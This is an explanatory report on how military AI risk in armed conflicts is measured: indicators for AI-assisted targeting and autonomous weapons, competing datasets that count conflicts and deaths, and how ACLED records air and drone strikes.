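# Indicators of military AI risk in armed conflicts: what is counted and what the counts show

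## Military AI, risk and what an indicator can show

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces in weapons, in software that helps staff choose targets, and in surveillance, cyber operations and logistics. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, says it is most worried about weapons that attack on their own, software that supports decisions to attack, and AI in cyber operations. The danger of such systems is hard to measure because armed forces keep most of the relevant information secret. Researchers, monitors and international bodies therefore work with indicators. An indicator is something people can observe and use to estimate something they cannot observe directly, as a doctor uses a temperature to estimate an infection. A proxy is an indicator that stands in for the quantity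 of interest, such as a count of drone strikes for the use of AI.

Take a single strike. What could an outsider observe afterwards that would show whether AI had made it more dangerous?

On the night of 2 to 3 February 2024, US aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One of the strikes, in the Iraqi city of al-Qaim, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres from a parked car. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that machine learning algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets. The US military later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence. Airwars, a non-profit that investigates civilian harm, and the newspaper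 *The Independent* then asked whether AI had caused the error. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first answered that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

This is about as good as public evidence gets. An official has spoken on record about the software, the victim is named and there is an admission, but the evidence does not link the software to the death. Even with that link, the question would be only partly answered. "More dangerous" implies a comparison, so someone would also have to work out what the same staff would have struck that night without the algorithms.

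### Weapons and software

"AI" is too coarse a category to measure. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) examine military systems one by one and find that criticisms of one often don't apply to the next. Face recognition of the kind Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine raises worries about false matches and ethnic bias. Primer's software, which picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio and summarises it, cannot mismatch faces but may misinterpret a dialect. A program that predicts when an aircraft needs maintenance has neither problem. A tally of "AI systems in use" would count all of these together and leave out weapons that select targets without AI, such as land mines.

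An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), its sensors register heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal, and it applies force when the readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Mines and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles work this way. Militaries have so far used most such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually with no civilians present and a person supervising.

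States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). A group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) has discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, and adds that a system still qualifies if an operator set the parameters of the target beforehand. Delegates argued at length over whether to include "identify", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks; a draft by the chair had only "select and engage". A weapon must meet every criterion in the definition, so adding "identify" can reduce the number of weapons counted but cannot increase it. The definition may still change. Anews' *UN sees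 progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the treaty's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, without a mandate for a binding treaty.

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or actions to human decision-makers. Armies have had such software for decades. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) distinguish older systems from newer ones. The older systems follow fixed rules and always return the same output for the same input, such as an aircraft's range given its fuel and speed. The newer ones extract patterns from large amounts of data, often in ways that are hard to trace. Israel's Lavender, which scores people by their likely links to armed groups, is one of the newer systems.

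A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that searches or waits over an area and then crashes into a target. The name describes how it flies but doesn't specify who picks the target. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals by simple and predictable tracking. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that other models can switch between having a person authorise the attack and having AI carry it out. Someone who recovers the wreckage of one may be able to identify the model without finding out which mode it was in.

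Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one a person has picked. Ukrainian firms sell it as a way to counter Russian jamming, because the drone can continue to the target by itself when the radio link drops. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes "locking on" to a pre-defined target. Wood and colleagues treat "last mile" autonomy as the most constrained form of autonomous weapon, though they accept that many such drones will not be properly autonomous. An army with 100,000 of these drones might therefore be counted as having 100,000 autonomous weapons or none, depending on the definition.

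Experts also disagree about whether the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is worth drawing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called it "pretty superficial in practice" in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, because people under time pressure tend to approve what the software proposes. The retired US general David Deptula told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the critical distinction is between AI that supports an attack and AI that controls it. The line is worth keeping for measurement, because whether a person approved a strike is a yes-or-no fact about procedure. A separate indicator is needed for how much thought went into the approval, since that is a matter of degree.

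### The targeting cycle and its traces

Soldiers call the process of attacking a target a "kill chain" or targeting cycle. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* describes it as running from detecting a target to assessing the outcome. Armies divide it into different stages. The six stages below follow Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature made with the AI Now Institute that walks through a fictional attack using existing technology.

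The cycle begins with sensor data. Algorithms scan satellite images for changes and flag unusual sites. In the story, they flag twelve within a month. The public sees mostly advertising about this stage. Wood and colleagues have to rely largely on Palantir's own web page to describe its data-integration platform, MetaConstellation, and they complain that journalists often repeat such marketing without examining it.

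During surveillance, software logs every phone that enters a marked area, intercepts messages and translates them. Almost none of this becomes public unless an insider discloses it. Khlaaf cites an Associated Press investigation of one Israeli case, in which a language model took an Arabic word for "payment" to mean "payload". People were put on a target list as a result, though someone caught the error.

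Identification is the step at which a person becomes a suspected fighter. In the fictional case, the software uses a man's contacts, posts and movements to give him a risk score. The man, Christo, scores seven out of ten, which is the threshold for membership of the enemy force, and the analyst has three minutes to check the evidence. By most accounts, Lavender's scores draw on similar material. Those accounts come mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so the public evidence about this step is mainly testimony, which emerges late and from few people.

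At the selection stage, staff decide which targets to attack, in what order and with what weapons. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, lists the AI-enabled tools in the US Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform developed around the Pentagon's Project Maven. These tools rank courses of action, match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage. Moore told Bloomberg that in exercises in late 2023 a recommendation engine "frequently fell short" of humans at proposing the order of attack or the best weapon. Officials sometimes release totals from this stage, such as the claim of over 1,000 US targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, but they seldom say which targets the software proposed.

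The strike itself leaves the most evidence. Airwars built its record of the al-Qaim attack from 33 sources, with photographs of a damaged car, munition remnants and the dead. This material is evidence of what the bomb did, but not of how the aim point came to be on a list. A crater looks the same whether an analyst or an algorithm found the building. Autonomous weapons are a partial exception, because the system that chose the target is part of the weapon and reaches the site with the warhead.

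The last stage is assessment, in which AI tools help to judge the damage. Militaries may publish a review of civilian harm, and monitors compile their own. Airwars has read hundreds of the American reviews and found that none had examined the technology used to choose the target. Even proof that AI was used would not establish what went wrong. RUSI's analysts, for example, think AI tools almost certainly played some role in the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but attribute the error to faulty old data that people failed to check.

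Most public evidence concerns the end of the cycle, while decision-support software is used mainly in the middle. Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own cases, it is difficult to identify what the software contributed to a particular use of force without privileged access. At al-Qaim, the only public sign of AI use was an interview.

### Risk and three harms

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. For a harm that can recur with every strike, the expected total is N × p × s, where N is the number of strikes, p the chance that any one of them goes wrong, and s the harm when it does. In a hypothetical case, targeting software cuts p from 4 to 3 per cent but allows a commander to strike 200 targets instead of 100. The expected number of wrongful strikes rises from four to six, so AI can make a war more dangerous even while making each strike safer.

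It is unclear whether p falls at all. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir demonstration of software that checks whether civilians are in or beside a building on a target list. Planners told Deptula that approving a target could take over 45 days in 2015, in operations against Islamic State in Syria. A tool that does the checking faster might well do it better too. A trade-show demonstration is weak evidence that it would, but it is enough to rule out the assumption that AI must make targeting worse.

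Three harms need separate treatment. The first is the unlawful or mistaken killing of civilians. The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian toll would be excessive relative to the military gain. Some attacks that kill civilians are therefore lawful, and a civilian death toll can include deaths from both lawful and unlawful attacks.

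Humans can lose control of a weapon without any wrongful death, as when it hits a legitimate target that no person chose. This is a practical concern because a user who cannot foresee a strike cannot judge whether it is lawful. Some also consider the loss of control wrong in itself, and casualty figures cannot measure that wrong. In a joint statement reported by Al-Monitor (2026), the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line".

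The remaining harm is escalation or accident between states. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI-equipped patrol on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. For this kind of harm, p in the formula is tiny and s may be enormous. A decade without such an accident would be weak evidence of safety, because with p so small, none would be expected in that time anyway.

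### Families of indicator

The indicators in use fall into five families.

| Family | What observers count | Why the count may miss the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Weapon models with autonomous functions; purchases | Armies may never switch the function on |
| Use | Attacks with an autonomous weapon or AI-supported targeting | Strike sites seldom show it |
| Speed and human review | Targets produced per hour or day; seconds of checking per target | Quick approval may follow careful work earlier on |
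| Harm | Civilians killed or injured, in total or per strike | Orders, terrain and the enemy's conduct change too |
| Exposure | Armed conflicts, strikes, drones launched | It shows how often harm could occur, with or without AI |

Figures for speed are easy to misread because some measure a machine's output and others measure the time a person spends reviewing it. Airwars quotes the US official then in charge of Maven, who said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, and an Israeli intelligence source, who told reporters that he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions. Comparing the two figures requires knowing how many people review Maven's decisions. One person checking all 1,000 in an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. If a team of 20, the size of a US targeting cell that Airwars mentions, divided them equally, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

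A rate is a count divided by a measure of exposure (the denominator), and the unit chosen for exposure can change the result enormously. The US operation of February 2024 struck seven facilities, with more than 85 targets and more than 125 precision munitions. The US military acknowledged one civilian death, which comes to one per operation, at most 1.2 per hundred targets, or at most 0.8 per hundred munitions. Autonomous weapons make the unit harder to choose, because the ICRC notes that lawyers disagree on whether several strikes by one weapon count as one attack or several. The ICRC's own view is that each time the system selects and engages a person or object is a separate attack.

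### Validity and reliability

An indicator is reliable if two observers who follow the same procedure would record the same thing. Counts of civilian deaths can be unreliable, as al-Rawi's case shows. Most sources, including people Airwars interviewed, described him as a civilian, but one Facebook post named him and another man, Sattar al-Jughaifi, among the "martyrs" of a militia brigade. Airwars therefore included both men only in the upper end of its range of civilian deaths. Another monitor with the same 33 sources would have included them in the lower figure as well if it had given less weight to a single post.

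An indicator is valid if it rises and falls with the risk it is supposed to track. Drone strikes are a common proxy for military AI, and observers can often agree on how many there were. But the operator of a remotely piloted drone may make every decision about the target, and some autonomous weapons use no AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. If an army carries out more strikes with piloted drones, the count rises even though the army may be using no more AI than before. Better record-keeping would not fix this, because the problem is the choice of what to count. A monitor would need to know what the software and the operator each did in every strike.

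## How armed conflicts are counted and classified

When armies are reported to have used AI targeting in several wars, readers need a total to judge how common that is. The easiest total to find is the number of armed conflicts in the world, which several institutes publish every year. Their latest figures range from 40 to 359, mostly because they use different rules for how much violence makes a conflict and where one conflict ends and the next begins. Some use statistical rules with a minimum number of deaths, while others apply legal tests that have no such minimum.

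### The Uppsala method

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, sorts organised violence into three non-overlapping categories. The main one is state-based conflict. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines it as a "contested incompatibility" over government or territory, in which armed force between two parties causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. At least one party must be the government of a state. An incompatibility is a stated disagreement, as when a rebel group announces that it wants to replace the government or make its region independent. UCDP calls the conflict a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in the year.

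Non-state conflict is fighting between two organised groups, such as rival drug cartels, neither of which is a government. One-sided violence is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an organised group. Both categories also have a threshold of 25 deaths a year.

UCDP's battle-related deaths include civilians who die in crossfire or in the bombardment of towns, so a civilian killed by an air strike in Gaza would normally count as a battle-related death. The classification of an attack can depend on its target. UCDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* classifies the attacks on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 as one-sided violence, because the towers were not a military target, and the attack on the Pentagon as state-based violence. A researcher who looked for the victims of AI-assisted bombing in the figures for one-sided violence would therefore miss most of them.

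UCDP applies the threshold of 25 deaths to each pair of opponents, which it calls a dyad. If a government fights two rebel groups and each fight kills 20 people in a year, the dataset records no conflict, despite the 40 deaths. If either fight kills 25, it records one. Because UCDP counts deaths by calendar year, 30 deaths between June and September qualify as a conflict, but the same 30 spread from November to February may leave both years below the threshold.

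UCDP counts at most one internal conflict over government per state each year, however many groups are trying to overthrow that government, but it counts a separate conflict for each disputed territory. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) report based on UCDP data, therefore lists five civil conflicts in Myanmar in 2025. Worldwide, the 65 state-based conflicts that year involved only 35 conflict countries.

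UCDP treats whoever controls a country's capital as its government. The Houthi movement controls Yemen's capital, Sanaa, so UCDP treats it as the government of Yemen, although most states do not recognise it. This is evidently why UCDP counts the Houthis' fighting with Israel, and with the United States and Britain in the Red Sea, as conflicts between states.

UCDP's staff search a database of more than 30,000 news sources. They usually download between 50,000 and 80,000 articles a year and code them by hand, then consult books, regional experts and reports by human rights groups. When sources disagree, they use the most reliable number as the "best estimate" and also record a low and a high estimate. They also need to know who killed the victims. UCDP accepts that its figures for Mexico's cartels are very low, because many victims are found dead in the morning and nobody claims the attack.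 Deaths from an unclaimed drone strike could be missed for the same reason.

### Classification in law

Lawyers classify conflicts to find out whether international humanitarian law (the law of war) applies and, if so, which part. They recognise two kinds of armed conflict, with very different thresholds.

An international armed conflict exists as soon as one state uses armed force against another. *International armed conflict in Ukraine*, an entry in the Geneva Academy's RULAC legal database, explains that the fighting needs no particular intensity or duration, and that classification depends on the facts regardless of what the governments intend. Occupation of another state's territory also qualifies. PreventionWeb's *International Armed Conflict (IAC)* says that a cyber operation can qualify too if its effects are like those of a conventional attack. It adds that no central authority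 classifies conflicts. Courts, governments, the Red Cross and scholars each make their own classifications.

When one of the parties is an armed group, the threshold is higher. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set it in 1995 in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. The judges held that a non-international armed conflict requires protracted armed violence between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Later judgments turned this into two tests:

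- **Intensity.** Judges look at how often and how long the sides have fought, which weapons they used, how many fighters took part, and how many people died or fled.
- **Organisation.** Judges look for a command structure, internal discipline, and the ability to plan operations, obtain weapons and negotiate as one body.

No single factor settles either test, and there is no number of deaths above which a conflict automatically exists.

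The legal and statistical approaches can disagree in both directions. Pettersson notes that the 1998 Omagh bombing alone was enough to lift Northern Ireland over the 25-death line that year, but a court would be unlikely to treat one bombing as protracted violence. Conversely, a border clash that kills three soldiers is an international armed conflict in law but is absent from UCDP's list. This second mismatch matters for AI risk because an accident like the one Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagined on a tense border could easily kill fewer than 25 people. If two states' uncrewed systems shot at each other and nobody died, a dataset with a death threshold would not record the exchange.

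### Why the totals differ

The count closest in method to UCDP's comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. SIPRI (2026) found armed conflict in 49 states in 2025. SIPRI counts countries, while UCDP's total of 65 counts conflicts, so Myanmar adds one to SIPRI's total and five to UCDP's. Measured in countries, SIPRI's total is larger, at 49 against 35, because its rule includes fighting entirely between non-state groups. Under that rule, given in *Armed conflict and conflict management* (Davis and Pfeifer Cruz, 2025), a country qualifies with 25 battle-related deaths or, exceptionally, with more than 100 deaths from explosions and other remote violence. Davis and Pfeifer Cruz placed ten of the conflict countries of 2024 in the Americas, while UCDP's list of state-based conflicts for 2023 has only Colombia there.

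The Geneva Academy applies the legal tests in *War WATCH*, a monitoring portal that covers 112 armed conflicts. Of these, 34 are international, including nine occupations, and 78 are non-international. Its total is higher partly because the Academy requires no minimum number of deaths, and partly because it lists each legal relationship separately, even when several exist in one country. The Academy updates the portal continuously, so 112 is a running total, not a count for the calendar year 2025.

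Applying the same law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reaches a higher figure. Its *Humanitarian Outlook 2026* reports around 130 armed conflicts in 2024, more than double the number 15 years before. The difference of about 18 is harder to trace than the others because the dates do not match and two teams of lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a group is organised enough to count as a party to a conflict. *How is the term armed conflict defined in international humanitarian law* says that the ICRC generally informs the parties of its classification, but this does not help outsiders compare the two lists.

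*Alert 2026!* (2026), from Barcelona's School for a Culture of Peace, has the shortest list, with 40 conflicts in 2025. To be included, a conflict must cause at least 100 battle-related deaths a year "and/or" have a serious impact on the territory and on human security, such as displacement or hunger. The report also merges more disputes into single conflicts. It counts Myanmar as one conflict and the western Sahel as another, whereas UCDP separates the Sahel disputes by country and territory.

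At the other extreme, HIIK (2026), a conflict research institute in Heidelberg, lists 359 conflicts for 2025. Of these, 138 were non-violent.

| Source | Total | What it counts | What qualifies | Between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School for a Culture of Peace | 40 (2025) | Conflicts, some covering a region | 100 deaths a year and/or serious impact | 9 "international" |
| SIPRI | 49 (2025) | Countries | Normally 25 battle-related deaths a year | 6 conflicts |
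| UCDP | 65 (2025) | Disputes over a government or a territory | 25 battle-related deaths a year in one dyad, with a state on at least one side | 8 |
| Geneva Academy | 112 (running total) | Legal relationships between parties | Force between states or occupation; otherwise intensity and organisation | 34, with 9 occupations |
| ICRC | About 130 (2024) | Armed conflicts in law | The same legal tests | No figure given |
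| HIIK | 359 (2025) | Political conflicts | Violence not required | 60 |

The last column, like the totals, has to be compared with care, because the sources define conflicts between states differently. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) lists the eight that UCDP counts. Five of them are also among SIPRI's six: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, and Afghanistan and Pakistan. UCDP adds Israel's conflicts with Syria and Yemen, and the Red Sea conflict. SIPRI adds the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. UCDP probably omits this conflict because it treats a state that sends troops to support rebels as a secondary party to an internal conflict. Soldiers from two states can therefore fight each other without UCDP counting an interstate conflict. The Barcelona school's "international" category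 is broader, and includes the Sahel and the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group.

### Did deaths rise or fall in 2025?

UCDP and SIPRI report different death tolls and opposite trends. UCDP reports that deaths in organised violence rose from about 187,000 in 2024 to 244,600 in 2025. SIPRI, which takes its figures from another monitor, Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), reports that they fell from 249,000 to 238,000.

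Different definitions explain some of the gap between the two series' totals. SIPRI's totals include deaths in protests and riots, and deaths in countries it does not class as being in conflict. The definitions do not explain why one series rises and the other falls, because both include the killing of civilians.

Sudan accounts for almost all of the difference between the rise in UCDP's total and the fall in SIPRI's. Rustad reports that deaths from one-sided violence rose from 14,200 to 76,500, an increase of 62,300, while UCDP's total rose by 57,600. Without one-sided violence, UCDP's figure falls from about 172,800 to 168,100, or nearly 3 per cent, which is close to SIPRI's fall of 4.2 per cent. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* attributes the surge mainly to the massacres that followed a paramilitary force's capture of El Fasher, a city in Darfur.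 Bartlett puts the number of civilians killed there in the tens of thousands. SIPRI's table gives 18,447 deaths for all of Sudan for the whole year, an increase of 11 per cent.

UCDP accepted a very high estimate for one city, while ACLED's data did not contain one when SIPRI used them. UCDP's coders may use an existing total for an incident if it fits their definitions and they can verify it independently, which helps when nobody could document each killing in a massacre. SIPRI warns that other public sources suggest higher death tolls in some cases. For example, 50,000 extra deaths in Sudan would raise SIPRI's total for 2025 to 288,000 and turn the fall into a rise of 16 per cent.

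Elsewhere the two accounts mostly agree. Both show fewer deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas. SIPRI's figure for Israel and Palestine fell by 44 per cent to 16,933. This drop of roughly 13,000 is larger than the net decline in SIPRI's world total. Both accounts also show more deaths in the war in Ukraine, although UCDP counts 94,700 dead there and SIPRI counts 78,350, with another 1,856 in Russia.

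Revisions make short-term trends even less reliable. *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) reported UCDP's first count for 2024 as almost 160,000 deaths, about 27,000 fewer than UCDP now gives. UCDP's total for 2025 is 53 per cent higher than that first count but only 31 per cent higher than the revised one. SIPRI raised its total for 2024 by about 10,000 between one yearbook and the next. It reports a fall of only 11,000 for 2025, so a similar upward revision next year would nearly erase the fall.

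World death totals are also a poor indicator of AI risk because events with no known link to AI can change them. UCDP's figure rose because of a series of massacres after a ground force took a city, and UCDP's account of them describes no use of AI. Plotting the spread of targeting software against deaths worldwide would produce a rising line with one dataset and a falling line with the other, and neither line would show what the software did.

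### How one war becomes several conflicts

UCDP's list for 2023 has a single entry for Ukraine, a conflict between Russia and Ukraine over government and over Crimea. Lawyers have divided it in several ways. Before the full invasion of 2022, RULAC's *Armed Conflicts in Ukraine* listed three conflicts: one between Ukraine and two separatist groups in the east, one between Ukraine and Russia, and the Russian occupation of Crimea. RULAC then stopped classifying the separatist conflict as a separate, non-international one because it judged that Russia had begun to exercise overall control over the groups. So although the war had become much larger, the count fell to two entries, which the Geneva Academy described as an international armed conflict and a military occupation.

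North Korea's entry into the war between Russia and Ukraine may have started a separate armed conflict. Its troops first fought Ukrainians in Russia's Kursk region on 4 November 2024. A contribution to the *Ukraine Symposium*, a series from the Lieber Institute for the law of war at the US military academy, argues that a distinct international armed conflict between North Korea and Ukraine had most likely begun on 23 October, when the troops moved in large numbers towards the front. SIPRI counts Russia, Ukraine and North Korea as parties to one conflict. Under UCDP's rules, a state that sends troops to support another is a secondary party and does not create a new dyad, or pair of warring parties.

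The sources disagree about the kind of conflict in Gaza as well as the number. UCDP's list for 2023 records it as "Israel (territory: Palestine)", an internal dispute over territory, and lists the fighting over southern Lebanon separately. The Barcelona school classifies it as international. The Geneva Academy's *Update of our Entry on the Military Occupation of Palestine by Israel* finds that Israel occupies Gaza because of the control it kept after withdrawing its ground forces in 2005. It also finds that Israel is in an international armed conflict with Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two groups the Academy regards as belonging to Palestine. The Academy concedes that this second finding is controversial and that most observers avoid classifying the fighting.

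The legal dispute is partly about whether Palestine is a state and whether it controls Hamas closely enough for the group's war to count as its own. *Classifying the Armed Conflict in Gaza* reviews the argument about control together with the arguments about occupation. Even if everyone agreed that Gaza was occupied, they might still disagree about how to classify the conflict. RULAC's *Contemporary challenges for classification* explains that some scholars look at who is fighting, and so call a war between an occupying state and an armed group non-international, while others apply the law of international conflict to everything that happens in occupied territory.

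### Choosing a denominator

The same evidence of AI targeting gives a different percentage depending on whose count of conflicts is used. If researchers had documented AI targeting in five conflicts, for example, those five would be 12.5 per cent of the Barcelona school's 40, 7.7 per cent of UCDP's 65, 4.5 per cent of the Geneva Academy's 112 and less than 4 per cent of the ICRC's 130.

Part of this spread comes from an avoidable error, which is using different counting rules for the numerator and the denominator. If the five are conflicts as UCDP defines them, a total of legal relationships is the wrong denominator. The five might include Ukraine and Gaza, and the Geneva Academy might list each of these as a conflict plus an occupation. If AI targeting then counts as present in all four entries, the five conflicts become seven in the Academy's units, and the share is 6.3 per cent.

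The share of conflicts involving military AI can also fall because the total number of conflicts rises. UCDP recorded 59 state-based conflicts in 2023 and 65 in 2025. Five cases would be 8.5 per cent of the 2023 total but 7.7 per cent of the 2025 total, even if no army had stopped using its software. Several of the added conflicts were brief, such as the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, but each counts as much in the total as a year of war in Ukraine.

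The share of conflicts with AI targeting looks very different when conflicts are weighted by deaths. By Uppsala's figures, the war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths in 2025. If it is one of the five conflicts with AI targeting, then those five make up 7.7 per cent of conflicts but account for at least 62 per cent of battle-related deaths. The first figure measures how widely AI targeting has spread among conflicts, and the second how much of the world's fighting takes place in wars where someone uses it. Neither is an estimate of how many people died because of AI targeting. The number of strikes, which monitors such as ACLED try to record, is a better denominator for that.

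Any such percentage is also a minimum, because AI use may go undocumented in wars that get little attention. Davis and Pfeifer Cruz offer a rough measure of attention. In their speeches at the UN General Assembly's yearly debate in September 2024, 144 states mentioned the Middle East and North Africa and 116 mentioned Ukraine, but only 60 mentioned Sudan's civil war. If investigators share those priorities, they will find AI more often in Gaza than in Darfur even if armies use it equally in both.

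SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* states that AI-assisted targeting and autonomous weapon systems are now "routinely used in armed conflicts". That may well be true of the wars that get the most attention, but the statement gives neither the number of conflicts in which these systems are used nor the total number of conflicts. A year earlier, Davis and Pfeifer Cruz wrote that most armed conflicts were fought with traditional weapons. The two statements can both be true if a few intense wars account for most of the use of AI.

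### What classification adds to an assessment of AI risk

The type of a conflict indicates which law governs an AI-assisted attack and who has duties under that law. It also indicates whether two states are already fighting, in which case an error could set off a larger war between them.

Gaza is a hard test of all three. The conflict's legal classification matters less than the long debate over it might suggest. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that at a minimum the rules for non-international conflict apply. Those rules include the basic duties towards civilians, so under either classification these duties bind Israeli officers who approve a target from Lavender. The classification also doesn't change the practical problem of recognising a member of Hamas who wears no uniform.

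A conflict's classification matters more for prosecution. The statute of the International Criminal Court lists a knowingly disproportionate attack as a war crime only in international armed conflict. That charge would fit a commander who saw software predict an excessive civilian toll and ordered the strike anyway. Classification also affects prisoners, because combatant and prisoner-of-war status exist only in international conflicts, according to another contribution to the Lieber Institute series.

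Conflict classifications provide less information about the parties than an assessor of AI would like. Whether Palestine is a party alongside Hamas depends on the unresolved questions above. Classifications can also omit companies and foreign governments that supply software. UCDP treats a state as a warring party only if it sends troops, and classes money, equipment and logistics as non-warring support. Under that rule, a government that provided another army with targeting software or satellite data would not appear as a belligerent, however much its contribution shaped the strikes.

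A conflict's type is based on who is fighting now, which is weak evidence of who will be fighting in a year. Several datasets classify the war in Gaza as internal, yet it helped bring states into combat with each other. Davis and Pfeifer Cruz describe how Israel entered direct conflict with Hezbollah and with Iran in 2024, and how the war spilled over into Houthi attacks on shipping. Readers could therefore be misled if they took SIPRI's "grey zone" as a sign that other states would stay out.

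Armed groups below the legal threshold for armed conflict may not be counted at all. Bamber-Zryd, an adviser at the ICRC, reports that the organisation was tracking more than 380 armed groups in 2025, and that only 36 per cent of them were legally parties to an armed conflict. About 12 per cent of the groups, or some 46, used aerial weapons such as drones. If these weapons were equally common among parties and non-parties, around 29 of the groups using them would not be parties to an armed conflict. The true number is probably lower, because groups strong enough to fly armed drones are more likely to meet the legal tests of intensity and organisation.

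If one of these groups, a gang with no clear command, bought drones with terminal guidance and killed 20 police officers in a year, the law of war would not apply. UCDP would not record a conflict, because 20 deaths is below its threshold of 25, and neither would the Geneva Academy. An indicator of AI risk should still pick up this kind of spread, because a criminal group would have obtained a weapon that can steer itself over the last stretch to a person. But if a monitor added the case to a numerator and divided by 65 or 112, the numerator would include an event that is not part of any conflict counted in the denominator.

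The same threshold changes what force the police may use. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows them to kill only when strictly necessary to protect life, so they could not use software to list gang members and strike them for their membership. Once the violence counts as an armed conflict, more permissive targeting rules apply. It can be unclear when that change happens. The Barcelona school dates the armed conflict in Haiti from 2024, while the Geneva Academy first classified the fighting between the authorities and the Viv Ansanm gang coalition as an armed conflict in a report published in February 2026. A drone strike in Port-au-Prince between those dates would have counted as part of an armed conflict only on the Barcelona school's list.

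## What strike records and incident databases say about AI

Anyone who wants to count strikes instead of conflicts will probably use ACLED, the monitor that supplies SIPRI's death tolls. Su Mon Thant (2026) reports in *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* that ACLED uses more than 5,000 sources in over 100 languages. Unlike UCDP, ACLED has no minimum number of deaths, so it can record a drone attack that hurts nobody. AI incident databases instead collect reports of AI that has caused harm or might do so, and some of those reports concern wars.

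### How ACLED records a strike

ACLED counts events, and its category "Air/drone strike" covers any attack from the air on the ground, by aircraft or drone, that happens without other fighting. A large bomb dropped by a jet and a grenade dropped by a small quadcopter therefore get the same label. ACLED puts missiles launched from the ground or the sea in a different category, with artillery.

Under its published rules, ACLED (2026) counts all strikes by the same actors in the same place on the same date as one event. In its example, four air strikes on one target in a day are one event, while strikes on four different places are four events. The count therefore depends more on how widely strikes are spread than on how many there are. ACLED warns that after intense fighting its totals may fall far short of the number of strikes in official statements.

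The meaning of "place" also varies. ACLED treats some cities as one location and divides others into neighbourhoods, so strikes on five neighbourhoods in a day may be one event or five. It is still dividing more cities, so a sudden rise in a city's event count may not mean there were more strikes. ACLED's update logs can help readers check whether the coding changed.

If an event involves several tactics, ACLED files it under the one that ranks highest in a fixed order. Battles rank above air strikes, so a drone attack during a firefight is filed as a battle. In Myanmar, ACLED recorded 4,704 events involving drones between January 2021 and October 2025. Su Mon Thant, an ACLED analyst, says that 1,688 of them took place within battles. A researcher who downloaded only the "Air/drone strike" events would miss 36 per cent of the total. The share missed would be smaller in a war where drones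 mostly attack distant cities, so comparing two wars this way could be misleading even if ACLED had coded both perfectly.

ACLED records an intercepted attack as "Disrupted weapons use" unless it still causes damage or casualties. It advises users who want to see all the strike activity in a war to combine this category with air and drone strikes and with battles whose notes mention such strikes.

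ACLED also records the type of drone only in those free-text notes, and only when its sources mention it. ACLED considers such details more useful for studying single events than for analysing trends. Even separating drones from piloted aircraft means searching the notes for words such as "drone".

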